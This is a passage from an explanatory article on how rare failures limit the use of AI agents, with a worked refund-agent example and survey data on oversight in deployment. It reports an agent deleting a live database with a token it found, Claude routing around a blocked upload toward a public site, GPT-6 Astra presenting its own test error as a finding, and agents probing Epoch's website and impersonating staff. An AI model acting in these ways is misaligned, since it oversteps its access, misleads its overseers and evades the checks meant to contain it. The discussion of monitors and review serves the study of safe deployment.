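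Remote assistance covers some of the remaining rare cases. When a car detects that it is unsure, remote staff can supply the answer if they reply in time. Karpathy thinks this makes driverless cars look more independent than they are, because companies have moved the person out of passengers' sight. He admitted that he doesn't know the specifics of Waymo's system, and Waymo says its staff answer questions while the car does the driving. But since Waymo won't disclose its staffing, outsiders can't tell how much its reliability depends on remote staff. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argues that the blackout shows a need to regulate remote operation, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

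When no help comes, a car can usually stop. This replaces a possible crash with a delay, which is a good choice on a quiet street but a bad one in front of a fire engine. Waymo can also send a fix to every car at once, so one car's mistake can improve the whole fleet within days. The weakness of this method, as the school bus cases show, is that an update that only partly works leaves the same fault in thousands of cars.

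### Where the comparison with software agents breaks

In some ways, driverless cars have a harder job than software agents. At 60 miles per hour a car travels 88 feet every second, so it often has to act before any person could advise it, whereas a refund agent can leave an order until Monday. A car also can't undo a collision, while Crane and Baude eventually got their files back. Software is easier to copy and change, too. Karpathy told Patel that work with bits is "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world, and a shop can run 30,000 simulated refunds in less time than it takes to map a city.

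Patel suggested that AI agents have another advantage. Developers spent much of the decade teaching cars to see and to make sense of unfamiliar scenes, such as a person waving traffic down the road. Language models already have much of that general understanding, so giving an agent a new kind of work might be more like taking a finished driverless car to a new city. Karpathy only partly agreed, because the models still had many gaps. They have improved a great deal since he said this in 2025, which strengthens Patel's point. But Waymo's problems with school buses and closed lanes arose after its service had passed 100 million driverless miles, so general competence doesn't guarantee that the last failures will be fixed quickly.

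In other ways agents have the harder job. Driving is one task, with printed signs and a rulebook that every driver has to learn. Customers can ask a general-purpose agent for almost anything, and no company can anticipate every request. Karpathy thinks software engineering is harder than driving in this respect, and that the damage from a software error can be almost unlimited, as when a security flaw exposes millions of people's personal data.

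Agents also get through their work much faster. Patel estimated that the average human driver makes one mistake every 400,000 miles, which is about 13,000 hours at an average of 30 miles per hour. If an agent were equally reliable per hour of work, a company running 1,000 copies around the clock would see a mistake about every 13 hours.

The comparison with driverless cars is most encouraging for agents with a narrow job. A refund agent can be limited to certain kinds of requests, ask employees questions, and stop safely, and its mistakes are usually easier to reverse than a car's. The comparison is much less encouraging for an agent that is supposed to do whatever its user asks, because Waymo built its service by keeping its cars out of most places.

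## How do engineers keep a rare case from disabling an agent?

Waymo chose where its cars drove and let them request help, which allowed it to begin service before the cars could handle every situation. A company can do much the same with a software agent by giving it fewer unusual cases, checking its work, having it stop before it acts on a doubtful case, and limiting the harm one mistake can do.

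### Narrowing the job

The shop could let its agent refund only recent orders paid for in one currency by one method, and send the rest to employees. If 90% of orders qualify, the shop gives up a tenth of its savings but avoids the two-currency problem. Because the rule lists what the agent may handle instead of what it may not, it also excludes combinations of cards, vouchers and gift balances that nobody has thought of.

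The shop could also replace part of the agent with a fixed workflow. Ordinary code would look up the order, work out the amounts and call the refund tool, and the model would only read the customer's message and write the reply. The model couldn't convert her gift balance at today's rate, because it would never handle the amounts. But code can only follow steps that a programmer planned, so employees would have to handle more of the unusual orders.

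An article in O'Reilly Radar describes a developer who used both methods in a blackjack simulation. A language model played hands by following strategies written in plain English, and code dealt the cards. At first only 31% of hands were correct. The developer reorganized the data that the model received and removed split hands, which require a player to keep track of two hands at once. After several more changes, including a switch to another model, 94% of hands passed. Part of that gain came from excluding split hands, which made the job easier.

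### Checking the result

A programmer can often write a useful check without knowing which cases will go wrong. The shop's check might require that the customer gets back exactly what she is owed in each currency, and that no payment method receives more than it contributed. A refund that omits the gift balance or converts everything into euros breaks the first rule. A refund to the Mastercard of a customer who paid by gift card breaks the second. Neither rule is written for a particular kind of odd order, so both can catch kinds that nobody has listed. But code can't check some facts, such as whether the tablet's screen arrived cracked.

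Companies often use a second model for checks that are hard to write as code, and that model makes mistakes too. In the blackjack simulation, a second model judged whether each hand followed the strategy. It was wrong 73% of the time, because it applied conventional ideas about blackjack instead of the developer's rules. When the developer replaced it with a lookup table, the pass rate rose from 48% to 79% with no improvement in play, because the model had been rejecting hands that followed the strategy.

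A check that approves too much is harder to notice. The first run of the simulation reported a pass rate of 57%, but a bug was letting bad hands through, and the real rate was 31%. Three AI advisers reviewed the software and missed the bug, and the developer found it only because the totals didn't add up. The shop could test its own check by occasionally submitting a refund it knows is wrong.

Monitoring can also reveal mistakes that look fine one at a time. Suppose a tenth of customers normally get some money back on a gift balance, and one morning none do. The agent or one of its tools has probably stopped handling gift balances. Some refunds will already be wrong, but the shop finds out the same day instead of at the end of the year.

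### Why trying again doesn't fix edge cases

When a check rejects a refund before any money moves, the harness can have the agent try again. If the agent fails 1% of the time and its attempts are independent, three attempts all fail only once in a million (0.01³). But suppose a fifth of its failures come from orders that it can never handle. The failure rate after *n* attempts is then about

0.002 + 0.008ⁿ

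and no number of attempts can bring it below 0.2%.

| Attempts | Failure rate if attempts are independent | Failure rate if a fifth of failures always recur |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 485 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 |

Three attempts remove almost all of the random slips and none of the edge cases.

Using a different agent for each attempt would help if the agents failed on different orders. Engineers once had the same hope for N-version programming, a method for conventional software in which several people write the same program separately and the system uses the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) explains that engineers first proposed this in 1978, but the cost put most of them off, and that people are trying it again now that language models can write extra versions cheaply.

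In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the program, and each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

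Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 127 expected if their failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. More than one student, working separately, missed the same unusual case by forgetting that the angle between such points can be either 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that shared faults may be more likely to survive testing, because they come from the parts of a problem that are hard for everyone.

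They caution that the result applies to one small program and doesn't prove that N-version programming is useless. Voting could still have prevented many of the failures, but it can't provide the reliability an engineer would calculate by multiplying the versions' failure rates.

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This also makes a model less useful as a judge, because it will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake.

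Voting among models can't produce the right answer if all of them are wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in the study failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. A statistical model that accounted for how often pairs of them failed together predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, and any errors in the answer key would look the same as shared failures. The newest models would probably fail on fewer problems. Still, a shop that had 67 models vote on an unusual refund request would have less protection than it might expect from so many models.

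A second model can still help detect errors. In the multiple-choice test, when two models were both wrong, their answers differed 40% of the time. The shop could call an employee whenever the models disagree, instead of using a third model to break the tie.

### A million steps without an error

Voting works very well when the errors are random slips. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). A single agent with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per move would make about 1,000 mistakes.

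Their system has three parts:

1. It gives every move to a fresh agent, which sees only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The agent returns one move and the new position.
2. It asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer is three votes ahead of any other.
3. It discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format, because these are signs that the model has become confused.

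If each vote is right with probability *p*, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that the right answer is first to lead by *k* votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

If *p* is 99.9% and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the system would finish the puzzle without a mistake about 99.9% of the time. It did finish without a mistake, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering.

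The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the agents only had to follow it. Each move has one correct answer, which makes votes easy to compare, and the researchers could measure the error rate in advance because they knew all the answers. The moves are also about equally hard, though a few had much higher error rates for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting to settle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that some important problems may be impossible to split into such small steps.

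The formula also shows that voting can make an agent less accurate on an edge case. Suppose the agent handles a two-currency order correctly only 40% of the time, and otherwise makes the same mistake. If the shop pays for extra attempts until one answer leads by three votes, the success rate falls to 23%, because each attempt is more likely to produce the wrong answer than the right one.

### Handing over in time

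An agent that can't handle an order can still do the right thing by passing it to an employee. How well this works depends on discrimination, the agent's ability to separate the orders it will get wrong from the rest. Suppose it would get 100 of 10,000 refunds wrong, and the shop wants employees to see at least 90 of those. If the agent's doubts are no better than chance, it has to hand over 9,000 orders. If it can flag 90 of the bad refunds and only 4% of the good ones, it hands over 486. In the Princeton results, some recent models' confidence was little better than chance on open-ended research, so a company probably shouldn't rely on the agent's doubts alone. A fixed rule about which orders to hand over works even when the agent has no doubts.

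The agent also has to stop before it does something it can't undo. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a missing instruction, a failed tool or conflicting evidence, so that the agent should act on one and hold back on the other. It gets credit only if it does both, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 scored below 50%. Models that were better at completing tasks weren't much better at holding back when they should.

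Some agents detected problems too late. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, an agent would cancel the flight before finding that the next one had no suitable seat. A refund agent could similarly refund the card before finding that its tool can't return the gift balance. The shop can reduce this risk by making the workflow run every look-up and check before the first payment.

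The tests predate the leading models of late 2026, and half of the tasks contain a trap, far more than an agent meets at work. Some evidence also suggests that agents ask for help at sensible times. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments. Somebody also has to be free to answer, as Waymo discovered when its cars all asked for help during the same blackout.

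### Reviewers who rarely see an error

Having an employee approve every refund often isn't safer than relying on the agent to ask, because the employee may stop paying attention. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses factories and aircraft, cites studies showing that even a highly motivated person can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

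Operators also lose skills they don't use. When the machine does the easy work, they are left with the hardest cases and less practice at handling them. An employee who has processed no ordinary refunds for a year may not know what a normal two-currency order looks like. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

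Recent data on programmers fit this account. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. The agents' code may have improved, which Yu and colleagues couldn't measure. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose also tended to write fewer comments over time.

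Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a controlled test in which a research firm paid 1,053 testers to work with a coding agent that asked permission for its actions. Once per session, the firm replaced a request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of how long the session had lasted.

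Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers had none of their own files at stake, so people may be more careful at work. But reports from real use suggest they often aren't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review played a part in 105. In 80 the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do to the files.

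Asking for approval less often should help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a person five actions a day, few enough to read carefully, with one that sends 500. The kind of request matters too. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Plans may need more changes, but they also give a person something worth thinking about. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that requests also show whether the user could recover from the action. For the tablet paid for by gift card, a useful request would show the original payment method beside the proposed one and warn that the shop can't recall the money.

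Anthropic found that experienced users let Claude Code work without approvals more often than new users, but also interrupt it more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. Interrupting can work if there is time to step in, but Crane's agent deleted his database in nine seconds.

### Limiting the damage

Some cases will get past all of this, so the shop also has to limit what a mistake can do. Crane's agent could delete a live database because the token it found gave it access to everything. A refund agent needs to read orders and request refunds, but not to delete records or pay an account that isn't on the order. If its credentials don't allow those last two actions, it can't take them by mistake. Such limits take effort to maintain, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out. A sandbox, which isolates an agent's tools from everything else, is safe, but someone has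 to configure it for each new thing the agent needs to do.

The shop can also cap daily refunds. If it normally refunds $40,000 a day, it could stop the agent when the day's total reaches $60,000. That would stop a runaway fault within a day, but it wouldn't catch one that overpays by $500 a day.

Staging delays an action's effects until something has checked them. In *Cordon* (Chen and Dong, 2026), the agent makes its changes on a separate copy of the data, and messages and other outward actions wait in an outbox until the system approves them. The shop could hold payments for a day, much as Railway now delays deletions for 48 hours. Customers would wait slightly longer, but the shop could cancel a wrong refund before the money left.

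The shop can't always undo an action after it takes effect. *Task-State Governance* (2026) distinguishes reversible actions from "compensatable" ones, where a second action makes up for the first, such as sending a correction after a mistaken message. It counts a settled payment as irreversible, and warns against undo buttons that make people think everything can be restored.

A company could ask people to approve only an agent's irreversible actions, which may be few. In a sample of about a million actions by agents using Claude, Anthropic judged that only 0.8% were irreversible. But the share depends on the job. In a refund, about one step in five is a payment.

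Undoing a whole task is harder than undoing one action. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls, describes two existing designs for this. SagaLLM plans a compensating action for each step in advance and runs those actions in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS has a separate undo agent that keeps a list of what the other agents did. Such designs are still unusual. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a way to roll back in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer could undo effects outside the agent's own system.

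Tools also give agents little information about undoing actions. According to *Can You Undo It?* (2026), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools has labels for read-only and destructive actions, but the labels don't directly include how to reverse an action, who may do so, what it costs or how long it remains possible.

A partial undo can cause new harm. If a shop restores its records to an hour ago, a refund it paid half an hour ago disappears from the records but not from the customer's account, and the agent may pay it again. To prevent this, the shop needs a separate list of payments that isn't rolled back. The agent's memory may also need correcting, because an agent's beliefs and its changes to the world don't roll back in the same way (*Revisable by Design*, 2026).

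*SecondChance* (2026), a test of how agents recover from errors, checks whether the agent restored the correct values and whether it first told the user about the error and got explicit agreement to the correction. A shop that takes back an overpayment without telling the customer may fix its accounts but still lose the customer.

### When safeguards fail

Safeguards can miss the same cases. If an automated check and an employee each miss one bad refund in ten, together they would miss one in 100 if their mistakes were independent. But both will approve a bad refund if the information they're given leaves out the order's gift balance. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, but only 6 of the 116 that the automated check had missed, or about 5%. Adding a person after the check would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

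Blocking an action can also lead an agent to try something stranger. Anthropic describes a case where Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead, but the automated check stopped it. Claude Code now goes back to asking a person after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, which at least limits how long an agent can keep looking for a way around the blocks.

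A control system has to be complex to handle many kinds of trouble, but Hochstein worries that this complexity makes it harder for people to understand when it fails. Hochstein also expects more capable agents to be harder to predict, and they might keep making changes while engineers try to fix an outage. That is a reason to give employees a simple way to stop every copy of the refund agent at once, even if the agent doesn't follow instructions.

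A safeguard that works well can also hide a growing problem. Bainbridge noticed that automatic controls can compensate for a fault until it is too large to control, and argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. Suppose the card company changes its message format and the agent's first attempt at each refund starts to fail, but the second usually works. Customers notice nothing, and the shop's success rate barely moves. If the shop counts retries as well as failures, it can find the fault before the second attempts stop working too.

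## How far do rare failures hold back the use of agents today?

Banks, utilities, manufacturers and retailers now use agents for real work. Where a mistake could be expensive, though, the agent usually does the preparation and a person makes the decision. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes several examples. At Duke Energy, an American electricity company, agents coordinate grid-planning simulations, and engineers review the results and make the decisions. At DBS Bank, chains of 70 to 80 specialized agents help prepare credit memos, and people are responsible for the final analysis.

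Compounding errors are one reason to put a person at the end of such a chain. If each of 75 agents did its part correctly 99% of the time, and none corrected another's mistakes, about 47% of the memos would be right (0.99⁷⁵).

Lyft, the ride-hailing company, has people handle problems that involve fraud or safety, but it doesn't script every step its agents take. Although fixed workflows make agents safer, Nick Ung of Lyft told Lorica that too much scripting can prevent an agent from handling situations its developers didn't anticipate.

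Lorica warns that most published results come from vendors or from the companies themselves. Companies are also more likely to publicize an agent that works than one they have withdrawn. So the examples are better evidence of how companies set up successful agents than of how many agents succeed.

### What builders report

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, asked the people who build agents. They received 306 answers to an online survey, 86 of them about agents already in production or in a pilot, and interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed agents. They did this between April and November 2025, so the results predate the leading models of 2026. Every survey question was optional, which left few answers to some of them:

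| Deployed agents in the survey | Share | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Take at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 |
| Take fewer than 5 steps before a person intervenes | 47% | 60 |
| Rely on people to check results | 74% | 31 |
| Rely on another model to check results | 52% | 31 |
| Mainly serve the company's own employees | 52% | 67 |

An agent limited to ten steps may not be closely supervised. The tablet refund took about five steps, and Pan and colleagues also describe the count as steps before *user* intervention, so an agent that sent the money by itself and then waited for the customer's reply could be among the 68%. The 74% includes experts who check results during development, so it doesn't mean that a person approves every action.

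In 16 of the 20 cases covered by the interviews, the team had set the order of the tasks in advance. For example, an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It works by itself within each task but can't change the sequence. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in a sandbox with strict automated tests.

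Another team's agent investigates software incidents and writes bug reports for engineers, but has read-only access to the live system. This restriction prevents the agent from deleting a database, as Crane's agent did. It doesn't make the reports more accurate, so a team that worried only about ordinary mistakes would gain little from it. Such restrictions are some of the best evidence that builders worry about severe failures as well as frequent ones.

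Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main challenge. In the survey, 38% of practitioners gave "core technical performance" as their top priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. But that category combines reliability with robustness and scalability, and reliability covers common mistakes as well as rare ones. We can't tell from the survey how many practitioners had rare, severe failures in mind.

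Seven of the interviewed teams had too few test cases and relied on experts while they built more. Five found that mistakes became more common as tasks became more complex. The team with the insurance agent often learned of a mistake only when it cost money or delayed a patient's approval. Some teams also kept old models running because a newer one would break workflows designed around the old one, so a better model doesn't always immediately improve an existing agent.

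### Who can use an agent with defects?

Marc Brooker's *It’s time to be right* (2026) offers a simple way to connect an agent's mistakes to the number of people who can use it. Brooker, who works at Amazon's cloud division, expects the rate of defects to limit the market for agents more than their capabilities do. His grid separates how often users experience defects from how serious those defects are:

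| | Minor defects | Serious defects |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | People whose work tolerates rough results | Almost nobody |
| Rare | Everybody | Mostly experts |

An agent that summarizes emails about a children's soccer league can make frequent mistakes and still be worth using. The same agent with permission to change customers' bank details might make fewer mistakes, but each could be serious. An agent's place in the grid depends on its job and permissions as well as the model.

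The argument against unsupervised agents centers on defects that are rare but serious. Brooker thinks an agent with such defects is still useful to experts, because they can review, debug and run its work. But he notes that debugging software often takes much more understanding than building it did. A business without engineers would have to hire some or use the agent only for safer work.

Brooker describes a more harmless defect. He asked an agent to draw a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with unusually heavy tails. The agent took five tries and kept responding that he was wrong about the shape. He knew the right answer, so the mistakes only wasted some of his time. Someone who had never seen the curve would probably have accepted the first drawing.

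However, the grid assumes that experts notice serious defects, and they may not, because people who review hundreds of good results tend to become less careful. Brooker's employer also sells several of the tools he recommends for preventing defects. Even so, he makes a sensible request for tests that record how severe each failure is, not just whether the agent passed.

### What checking costs

An agent that needs supervision saves time only if checking and correcting its work takes less time than doing the work without it. Let *c* be the time to check one result, *q* the share of results that need repair, *r* the time to repair one, and *w* the time to do the job by hand. The agent saves time if

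c + q × r < w

Suppose an employee takes eight minutes to process a refund. Checking an agent's draft takes two minutes, and the employee has to redo 5% of the drafts from scratch. Each refund then takes an average of 2 + 0.05 × 8 = 2.4 minutes, which saves 5.6 minutes. Now suppose the orders are more complicated, so that checking takes six minutes and a quarter of the drafts are wrong. The average becomes 6 + 0.25 × 8 = 8 minutes, and the agent saves no time.

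Better models reduce *q* but don't necessarily reduce *c*. In an essay on code review that Rangle (2026) quotes, the engineer Addy Osmani argues that AI has made code much easier to write but no easier to understand. He recommends reviewing code more carefully when a mistake would do more harm.

Rare failures make that difficult, because the reviewer has to check every result to find the few that matter. At $30 an hour, the eight minutes of work that the agent replaces are worth $4, and a two-minute check costs $1. If the agent causes a $40,000 loss once in 5,000 refunds, the losses average $8 per refund. The shop's average gain with review is

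$4 − $1 − $8 × (share of bad failures that reviewers miss)

The shop makes money by using the agent only if reviewers catch more than 62.5% of the bad failures. If they catch 90%, the shop gains $2.20 per refund, though the agent would lose it money working alone. If they catch only 13.6%, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the shop loses about $3.90 per refund by using the agent.

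Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed save time by having another model rate its confidence in each response. Experts check the doubtful responses and a random sample of the rest. The sample helps them find common mistakes that the model missed, but they find rare ones slowly. If a failure occurs in one of every 5,000 refunds and employees check a random 5%, they will see it only about once per 100,000 refunds.

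### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested whether models could do its employees' jobs. In a smaller first attempt in February 2026, described in *How close is AI to taking my job*, one of its researchers gave agents a set of his regular tasks. The agents failed all of them, though he expected this to change by the end of the decade.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a larger test from October, and *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) explains its design. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model received about the same context as a new employee, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

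Epoch graded the results with a checklist of the standards it applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely leave the task to the model. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those results if an employee had submitted it, so the score doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the work. They may also have met mostly the easier standards.

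The models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. Fable 5.1 studied many examples of Epoch's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models.

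Newer models did not change the overall result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November test of those two models and four others on Epoch's real work tasks. None of the six met the standard for employees, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of general capability.

The faults from October are mostly ordinary. A cluttered chart is easy to see and harms nobody. If a model needs correction on every task, that is enough to explain why a company keeps its staff, without any argument about rare cases. The mistaken research finding is more worrying because a reader could easily believe it, but it was still an error of judgment on normal work.

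The test was also far too small to measure rare failures. Six models tried each of 11 tasks once, for a total of 66 attempts. Even if none of the attempts had been destructive, the rule of three would exclude only destructive failure rates above about 4.5%.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a different kind of failure. In three events in October, agents probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff during another company's alignment evaluation. They reached no private data, but an employer would hesitate to give an agent access to accounts if it might behave like that, however good its charts are.

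Ordinary quality also limits agents in paid freelance work. Import AI (2026) reports that the share of online freelance projects that AI systems could complete rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Despite this rapid progress, agents still can't complete about five in six projects to the client's standard. Rare failures matter more for routine jobs, such as refunds, where agents already do well enough that someone might consider removing the reviewer.

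One of Epoch's tasks, making a basic chart, has already reached that point. The researchers dropped it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. Checking also takes little time, even when the model fails, because a bad chart is easy to spot.

### Agents that spread anyway

Coding agents are the best counterexample to the claim that rare failures keep agents out of use. Programmers adopted them when the agents still made many mistakes. Pan and colleagues point out that code is unusual because compilers and tests can check it quickly, whereas most agents get no fast, automatic signal of a mistake. In the formula for checking, tests reduce *c* for a large share of errors. Programmers can also review a change before it takes effect.

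Tests still catch only what somebody thought to test. In the incidents that hurt Lemkin and Crane, a coding agent ran a command on live data, so neither began with faulty code that reviewers missed. Code review is enough protection only if the agent can't take harmful actions while it writes the code.

Agents have also spread to office work on ordinary computers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that can fill in online forms, update customer records and organize a calendar. The model is on sale for such work even though it scored only 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. However, OpenAI usually adds safeguards, including an automatic review of the model's actions and a policy on when it must ask for confirmation.

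Consumer agents have reached even more people. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with the company's agent, Muse, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. OpenAI's competing agents, called Dots, can send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. Fortune reported that on December 2 OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month.

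These numbers are strong evidence against the broadest version of the claim. Millions of people are willing to try an agent that can't handle every situation. But the number of accounts doesn't show how many people use the agent regularly or let it spend money without asking them first.

A rare failure may also deter individual users less than it should worry the company. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake once in 100,000 tasks, and 10 million people each give it one task a day. The average user would wait about 274 years for a serious mistake, so most users would reasonably call the agent reliable. The company would still be responsible for 100 serious mistakes a day.

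### Other reasons companies move slowly

Unreliability holds agents back, but so does the work many companies must first do to put their records in order. Lorica reports that Tottenham Hotspur, an English football club, spent about two years combining customer records and replacing disconnected systems before it launched an agent for its fans. HEMA, a Dutch retailer, built its assistant on a catalog of internal systems it had maintained for years.

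Wood Mackenzie, a research and consulting firm, found that 88% of its AI trials had never reached widespread use. The figure doesn't include the reasons, so it doesn't show whether the technology was at fault. The company responded by building a shared platform for developing and running agents, which suggests that a lack of common tools was at least part of the problem.

In five of the 20 interviews by Pan and colleagues, existing software systems and their security and compliance requirements also limited what the agent could do or where the company could use it. Changing those systems quickly is risky. Linford (2026) reports in *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* that bank executives and the US National Security Agency told Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had caused outages.

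Price matters most for cheap, routine tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. But the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed considered the cost of running a model negligible compared with the salaries of doctors or senior engineers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also writes that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster than it did for any earlier transformative technology. Price therefore better explains why a shop doesn't use the best model for $4 refunds than why a bank keeps people in charge of loans.

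Other businesses can also refuse to deal with an agent. Linford (2026) reports in *An OpenAI agent reached Canberra as AI oversight emerges* that Amazon blocked Meta's agent in September. Even a perfectly reliable shopping agent can't be used on a site that blocks it. Much work also happens away from computers. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls computer use just one task among many in most jobs. Mollick also finds that the latest models' weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations.

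Several of these explanations overlap with unreliability. Poor data can create an edge case. If a shop has two records for the same customer, an experienced employee may know which one is out of date, but the agent may refund the wrong account. Security depends partly on how the agent responds to unusual messages, and 69% of the deployed agents in the survey by Pan and colleagues retrieve confidential data. Liability makes companies cautious mainly because an agent might do harm, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI illustrates. A company that delays its agent on a lawyer's advice may be responding to the risk of rare failures, even if it has never had one.

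Habit is harder to assess. A manager may keep approving refunds simply because the company has always required a signature. Pan and colleagues found that builders often include human review deliberately and expect it may last even as agents improve. That could reflect sound judgment about rare failures or a preference for familiar procedures, and an outsider can't tell which from the approval step alone.

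### How much of this is due to rare failures?

The available surveys are not enough to estimate a percentage. The survey by Pan and colleagues covers agents that had reached at least a pilot, so its main results would leave out a company that abandoned its agent after losing a database. This would understate the importance of severe failures. Surveying the engineers who build agents may have the opposite effect, because they work mainly on technical problems. Lawyers at the same companies would probably have given governance more than 3%.

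Where companies restrict agents is more informative. Lyft sends fraud and safety problems to people, and other teams give agents read-only access or a sandbox. These measures limit how much harm a mistake can do more than how often mistakes happen, as one would expect if rare failures were a serious concern. They suggest that rare failures limit how much authority companies give agents more than whether companies use them at all. But companies may also have other reasons for these restrictions. For example, a bank might have to keep a person responsible for lending even if its agents never made a mistake.

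A better survey would ask, for each action, how often the agent gets it wrong, whether the company can reverse it, and whether a person has to approve it first. If companies dropped approval for reversible actions that agents often get wrong but kept it for irreversible ones that agents rarely get wrong, the most likely reason would be fear of rare failures. Pan and colleagues plan to audit deployed systems directly, which could provide some of that evidence.
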